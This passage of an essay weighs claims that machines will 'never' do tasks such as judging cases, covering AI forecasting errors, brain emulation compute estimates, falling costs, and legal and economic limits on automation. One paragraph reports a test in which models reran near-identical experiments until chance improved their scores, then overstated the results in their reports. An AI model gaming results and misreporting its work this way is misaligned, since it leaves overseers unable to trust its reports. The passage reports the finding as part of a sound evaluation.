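Some forecasts fail for reasons that have little to do with what machines can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, predicted that within about five years computers would read scans better than radiologists and the profession would disappear, but it hasn't. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece against regulating AI, quotes his explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and only interpreted scans. Hinton still thinks AI is taking over that part of the work.

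### Recent forecasts

Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months took six to eighteen.

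| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
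| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

The mathematics milestone came less than two years after the researchers made their forecast, and 28 years earlier than they had predicted. Todd did little better. In 2025 he gave the milestone only a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

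These errors are less independent than they look. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so everyone who expected a slowdown erred in the same direction. Another group of forecasters did well over a shorter period. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. Their forecasts were fairly close on two other tests but 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills.

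### What models still failed at in autumn 2026

Besides the clumsiness of robots, even the best models had clear weaknesses in autumn 2026, including research with no fixed answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training AI. The aim was to match the gains from a recent human-devised method that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

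OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its own method's slow speed, apparently by copying earlier techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, and their reports overstated the results. Two newer models couldn't match the human method even though they had probably seen it in their training data. The test used only one human method, so it can't show how models would do on research in general.

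*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result from a team based at Princeton. The team gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the research questions from two unpublished papers. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected them. The agents had some impressive ideas but dropped them because of poor data, gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and left over half of one budget unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the faults are specific enough for others to check in the agents' logs. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported that five models had also fallen short of the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research problems.

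These results don't show that machines will never do original research. Dreyfus had the same kind of evidence about chess in 1965, and Owen and Bye themselves say that recent models do far better than models could have done a year earlier.

### What the record supports

Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, writes of a "long record" of forecasts that AI will never do something, which it then does. Such a record can hardly contain anything else, because events can refute "never" but can't confirm it. These past errors therefore don't show that people who say "never" now must be wrong.

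Suppose that in 1960 people made 100 claims that machines would never do something, that 90 of them are true, and that machines have since refuted eight of the ten false ones. A list of the claims settled so far would contain only those eight, all of them wrong, even though 90% of the original claims were right. The failures also make better stories, so people still retell Dreyfus's defeat, but hardly anyone remembers that Levy won his bet.

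A fair test would start with a complete list of claims, written down in advance, and count how many had failed by a certain date. Forecasting surveys do this for predictions that something will happen by a given date. Nobody seems to have done it for claims that something will never happen, and Turing's list is too vague to use.

The record is better evidence about people's reasons than about their conclusions. Pointing to the weakness of current machines has been a bad way to predict what later ones can do, and so has assuming that one impressive skill requires all the others. Anyone who relies on either reason today should expect to be wrong fairly often. A computer's win at Go does much less to undermine a claim based on a different reason, such as a belief that human thought depends partly on a soul.

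The successes don't show that machines will master every other task, either. Open-ended research and legal judgment lack the automatic checks that chess and formal proofs have. They may turn out to be like Bar-Hillel's few remaining problems, which is a reason to expect slower progress on them.

### Perpetual motion and the trisected angle

Some claims of "never" have held for centuries. No one has built a machine that gives out more energy than it takes in, and no one has found a way to divide every angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge.

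The reason for trusting the claim about angles is a proof that Pierre Wantzel published in 1837:

1. Starting from a line of length 1, a compass and straightedge can produce only lengths that come from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots.
2. Each new square root at most doubles the degree of a length, meaning the highest power in the simplest equation with whole-number coefficients that the length satisfies. So the degree of any length that these tools can produce is 1, 2, 4, 8 or another power of two.
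3. Dividing an angle of 60 degrees into three would produce a length *x* equal to the cosine of 20 degrees, which satisfies 8*x*<sup>3</sup> − 6*x* − 1 = 0.
4. No simpler equation will do, so *x* has degree 3. Three isn't a power of two, so these tools can't produce *x*.

An impossibility theorem covers every construction anyone will ever try, so nobody has to wait and see whether one succeeds. Conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion, isn't a theorem, but physicists have tested it in so many other ways that their confidence doesn't depend on the record of failed machines.

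In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine trisections of the angle or perpetual motion machines. It had no proof that either was impossible. Wantzel's proof that some angles can't be trisected with compass and straightedge came more than sixty years later, and physicists had not yet established the conservation of energy. The Academy was right about both, so a long run of failures can lead people to a correct "never" before anyone has a proof.

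Papert compared anyone who tried to settle what chess programs can do by general philosophy to "circle-squarers and inventors of perpetual motion machines". The comparison is a little unfair to Dreyfus, who had no proof of his claim but wasn't ignoring a proof against it, as circle-squarers do. Even Wantzel's proof that some angles can't be trisected applies only to constructions with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. The ancient Greeks could trisect any angle using a compass and a ruler with two marks on it.

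## From possible in principle to built and used

Even if a computer could in principle do a judge's work, somebody would still have to find the program, pay for it and get permission to use it. One way to get the program would be to copy it from a working brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how people might do this. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and scan them. Software would trace the neurons and their connections through the images, and a computer would run the resulting model with a simulated body attached.

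For this method, the builders need an inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects the others. If they get both right, a model of a judge's brain should judge well even if no one can explain how the judge does it. The builders also need enough theory to know which parts to record. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could ever obtain such a model.

### How much detail a copy would need

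Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail for modelling a brain. A model at level 4 contains every neuron and connection, and reproduces when each neuron fires. Level 5 adds the electrical state of each short stretch of a neuron's branches, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals there. Finer levels add proteins, then single molecules, and finally quantum states. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, the consensus was that a copy would need a level between 4 and 6. People who attend a workshop on copying brains are probably more optimistic about it than most neuroscientists.

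Any such copy depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that fine-scale events affect the larger scale only in ways a simple summary can capture. Computers have this property, so someone can copy what a chip does without tracking its electrons. Turbulent water lacks it because the smallest eddies affect the largest. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that copying a brain would be infeasible if brains turned out to be like turbulent water at every scale.

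The amount of computing needed depends enormously on the level. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, starts from the signals between neurons. A brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each receives an average of between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second. At the top of both ranges, that makes

10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 1 spike a second = 10<sup>15</sup> spikes through synapses a second.

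In the simplest model, each spike takes one arithmetic operation, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The total is then between 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, at the bottom of both ranges, and 10<sup>15</sup>, at the top. If synapses are more complicated and each spike takes 100 operations, the top figure rises to 10<sup>17</sup>.

The table repeats the calculation for finer levels, using Sandberg and Bostrom's figures. The last column shows how long a computer as fast as Japan's Fugaku, with enough memory, would take to reproduce one second of brain activity. Fugaku cost about $1 billion and can do about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second.

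| What the model tracks | Calculation | Operations a second | Time for one second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes only, one operation each | 10<sup>15</sup> spikes × 1 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.0025 seconds |
| Every synapse, updated each millisecond (level 4) | 10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 10<sup>3</sup> updates × 10 | 10<sup>19</sup> | 25 seconds |
| Voltages along each branch (level 5) | 10<sup>15</sup> stretches × 10<sup>4</sup> updates × 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 7 hours |
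| Chemical concentrations (level 6) | 10<sup>18</sup> quantities × 10<sup>4</sup> updates × 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 290 days |
| Single molecules (level 10) | 10<sup>25</sup> molecules × 10<sup>15</sup> updates × 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> years |

Sandberg and Bostrom themselves give 10<sup>18</sup> for level 4, but as Carlsmith points out, the numbers they multiply come to 10<sup>19</sup>.

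Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup>. The brain's energy supply is one reason to expect an upper limit on the computation needed. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. A model that tracked every molecule would therefore do far more calculation than the brain seems able to, and most of it would probably make no difference to what the person does. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, partly because not every step in a computation has to erase anything.

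If Carlsmith's best guess is right, speed is no longer the obstacle, since a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip can do several times 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second. Memory is a bigger problem. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons would take only about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second but one to two terabytes of memory, and the same chip has 0.288 terabytes. Engineers can connect many chips, but then they have to move data between them fast enough.

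### What scientists had mapped by 2026

In 1986 biologists published the first wiring diagram of a whole nervous system, that of a worm with 302 neurons. Forty years later, Januszewski and Jain announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far, in *A connectomics milestone* (2026). According to *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026), the map contains over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, and took about ten years to make.

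Maps of mammal brains still cover only tiny samples. As of 2025, the largest dense map of mouse tissue covered a cubic millimetre, or about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample was about the same size, around a millionth of a human brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

Some simulations based on these maps already make good predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model of the fly brain with over 127,000 neurons, each a very simple unit. Its makers fitted only one number to the data, the overall strength of the synapses. Of the model's 164 experimental predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent were correct. Hobbyists have used the newer map to make a simulated fly brain play the video game *Doom*. But as IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa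 girare DOOM* explains, the programmers chose which cells would trigger which commands, so the simulated fly was not acting on its own.

Researchers have also used Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex at rest, in enough detail to include parts of individual cells, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, told GEN that the simulation was "only the first step". Simulating a cortex at rest does not show that a simulated mouse could find food or learn a maze.

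The missing information is mostly about how the parts behave. Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons and where they touch, but very little about each neuron's receptors and ion channels, which help determine how strongly it responds. Hundreds of chemical signals also adjust the brain's activity, and researchers can track only a few. Nobody knows how much a copy of the brain would depend on the rules of learning or the cells that surround neurons.

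Recording living brains could fill some of these gaps, but no one has yet recorded every spike from at least 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal, even the worm. In a mouse, light scatters so much that microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top millimetre or so. Researchers will therefore have to infer what most mammal neurons do from their structure, and they don't yet know how. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names the shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

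Copying a judge's brain is therefore clearly infeasible at present, and few people have tried very hard to make brain emulation work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

### Why copying may be unnecessary

An emulation reproduces the processes inside a brain, whereas a simulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues use the term, only has to produce the same outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer.

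This would be a serious failure in a copy of a particular person, but it matters much less in a machine that has to do a job. A litigant, for example, needs a sound judgment, which doesn't have to draw on a particular judge's childhood memories. The AI systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 did so without copying any mathematician's brain.

Estimates based on the brain can show that some amount of computing is enough for a task, but not that a machine needs that much. Carlsmith compares them to planning a brick bridge by studying an old one nearby. The builder might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer, and the old bridge can't show how many fewer.

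Having enough computing power also doesn't by itself produce a machine that can do everything people can. Training a system can take far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that takes about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as many. If the brain does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, Carlsmith's best guess, it does roughly 10<sup>24</sup> in the billion or so seconds of a person's first thirty years. By 2025, AI companies were already using over 100 times as many in their largest training runs. Those runs didn't produce a machine that could do everything a thirty-year-old can, so either the brain learns much more efficiently, perhaps because evolution gave it a head start, or it does more computing than Carlsmith's best guess.

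### What evolution shows

Evolution is the main evidence that people can find the right program without copying one. As Chalmers argued, a blind process produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to produce it too, unless evolution needed enormous luck.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the objection about luck in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). In a big enough universe, intelligent life will evolve somewhere however rare it is, and everyone who asks how much luck that took will live on a planet where it happened. Our own existence may therefore be very weak evidence about the answer.

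Shulman and Bostrom point to other clever animals as evidence that avoids this problem. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived over 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must belong to an intelligent species, but their planet doesn't have to contain clever octopuses and crows as well. The fact that ours does suggests that evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system is not extremely unlikely. Only one surviving lineage went on to develop language and law, though, so other species don't show that the later steps were easy.

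The conclusion also depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. On one view, we should favour theories on which more observers exist, so our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection can be wholly answered on this view, but only moderately weakened on rival views.

Even if evolution needed no special luck, engineers couldn't simply repeat it on a computer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimates that about 10<sup>25</sup> neurons are alive at any time, mostly in insects and other small creatures. Simulating them cheaply, at 1,000 operations a second each, and fitting a billion years of evolution into one year of computing would take

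10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> operations a second,

or about 25 billion billion Fugakus. Engineers need shortcuts, and they have some. They can reward intelligence directly, while natural selection spent most of its effort on matters such as resisting parasites. They can also train a network on what people have already written. These methods have produced machines that use language, which is better evidence about what engineers can do than anything in the fossil record.

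### "Too expensive" is a claim with a date

Early versions of a technology often cost far more than anyone would pay to use them. Mapping the worm's nervous system cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on young zebrafish has cost roughly $100 per neuron. At the worm's price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $1.4 quadrillion, more than ten times what the world produces in a year. At the zebrafish price, it would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests that the cost might approach $1 per neuron by 2030, and at that price mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion.

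Forecasts of such costs can go out of date quickly. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's mistakes. Within two years, better AI had cut the most important errors by a factor of ten or more. Zanichelli and colleagues report that correcting a map now costs about as much as making the images, at least for cubic-millimetre pieces of mouse brain.

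The price of using AI has fallen even faster. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, or 750 times less.

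The rate varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost of solving a problem was falling 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on a harder one. But even the slower rate soon changes what is worth automating. Suppose a machine can do a piece of legal research for $1,000 and a person can do it for $100. The machine will become cheaper than the person in about eleven months if its cost falls 13-fold a year, and in about two years if it falls 3.23-fold a year.

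These trends could slow down, and they apply to a fixed level of performance. The best new systems often cost a great deal to run at first, but the same capabilities soon get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the best available by a year or less. Anyone who claims that machine judges will *never* be affordable has to explain why the price would stop falling before it reaches a judge's salary.

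### Tasks that belong to people

Chess programs now play far better than any person, but they will never win a title reserved for human beings, however cheap they become. Their exclusion doesn't reflect a lack of skill. If the organisers let programs enter, a program could win, but the event would no longer be a human championship.

Sacraments are a more complicated case. In Catholic law only a priest can absolve someone in confession, and only a baptised man can become a priest, so a machine could say all the right words without absolving the penitent. A believer who thinks that Christ established these conditions can conclude that a machine will never be able to give absolution, while an outsider may see only a rule of the Church. Baptism is different, because in an emergency anyone with the right intention can perform it, even a non-Christian. Whether a machine could baptise would seem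 to depend on whether it counts as a person and can intend anything, not on its physical skill.

Laws can require that a human make a decision, whether or not a machine would decide better. In 2022 China's Supreme People's Court said that AI must not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology advances. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a ruling about someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Such rules can last for a very long time, but the people who make them can also repeal them, even if the technology hasn't changed. In 1865 the British Parliament required a person to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle on the road, and the requirement lasted for 31 years.

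A law can also reserve a decision for a person while letting machines do most of the work. European data protection law generally gives people a right not to face important decisions based *solely* on automated processing. A bank might have software score each applicant and a clerk approve whatever the score suggests. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Without such a rule, a machine could in effect decide every court case while a human judge signed the judgments.

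Many people also prefer to get some services from other people. They buy handmade pots with small flaws, and they still watch human chess players decades after Deep Blue. But such preferences can fade. Many buildings went on employing lift operators for decades after passengers could work the lifts themselves, partly because passengers felt safer with an operator. Hardly anyone misses them now. Nobody can tell in advance whether the preference for human judges will last, as it has for human chess players, or fade, as it did for lift operators.

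### What can be automated and what would be

Even where no rule or taste favours people, an employer might not use a machine that could do the work, because it would cost more than it saved. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), a study of tasks that computer vision could take over, Maja Svanberg and colleagues describe a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6 per cent of their time checking the food by eye. A perfect camera system would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, less than it would cost to develop and maintain. They estimate that American firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23 per cent of the work that vision systems could do, measured by wages. That figure depends on prices at the time, and would rise if systems became cheaper, for example because thousands of bakeries shared one.

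Pascual Restrepo looks much further ahead in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AGI exists, by which he means that computers can do all economically valuable work, and asks which work people would still do. His answer depends on whether a shortage of that work would hold back the growth of the whole economy. If it would, he calls it *bottleneck* work, and generating energy is a plausible example. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work as the supply of computing grows. Growth can continue without more of the rest, which he calls *supplementary* work, and people may keep doing some of it permanently, even though computers could do it too.

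A machine that can do a job may not be used for it, because computing has other uses. Suppose the same amount of computing could do either medical research worth £500 an hour or hotel reception work worth £20 an hour. As long as computing is scarce, its owner will use it for research, and the hotel will employ a person. It could then be true that reception work will never be fully automated, even though a machine could do every receptionist's job.

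Having a job in such an economy wouldn't guarantee good pay. Restrepo finds that wages approach the value of the computing needed to replace the worker. If a computer could do the receptionist's job with computing worth £2 an hour, the hotel would have no reason to pay her much more than that, unless its guests wanted a person at the desk. Total wages might still be substantial, but their share of the economy would shrink toward zero as computing grew.

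Restrepo's model assumes that AGI will arrive, so it does not show that it will. It also leaves open which jobs would be supplementary. Courts might be a bottleneck, since businesses can't easily make deals that nobody will enforce. If so, a country that legally required judges to be human would give up some growth, and its voters could reasonably decide that this was worth it.
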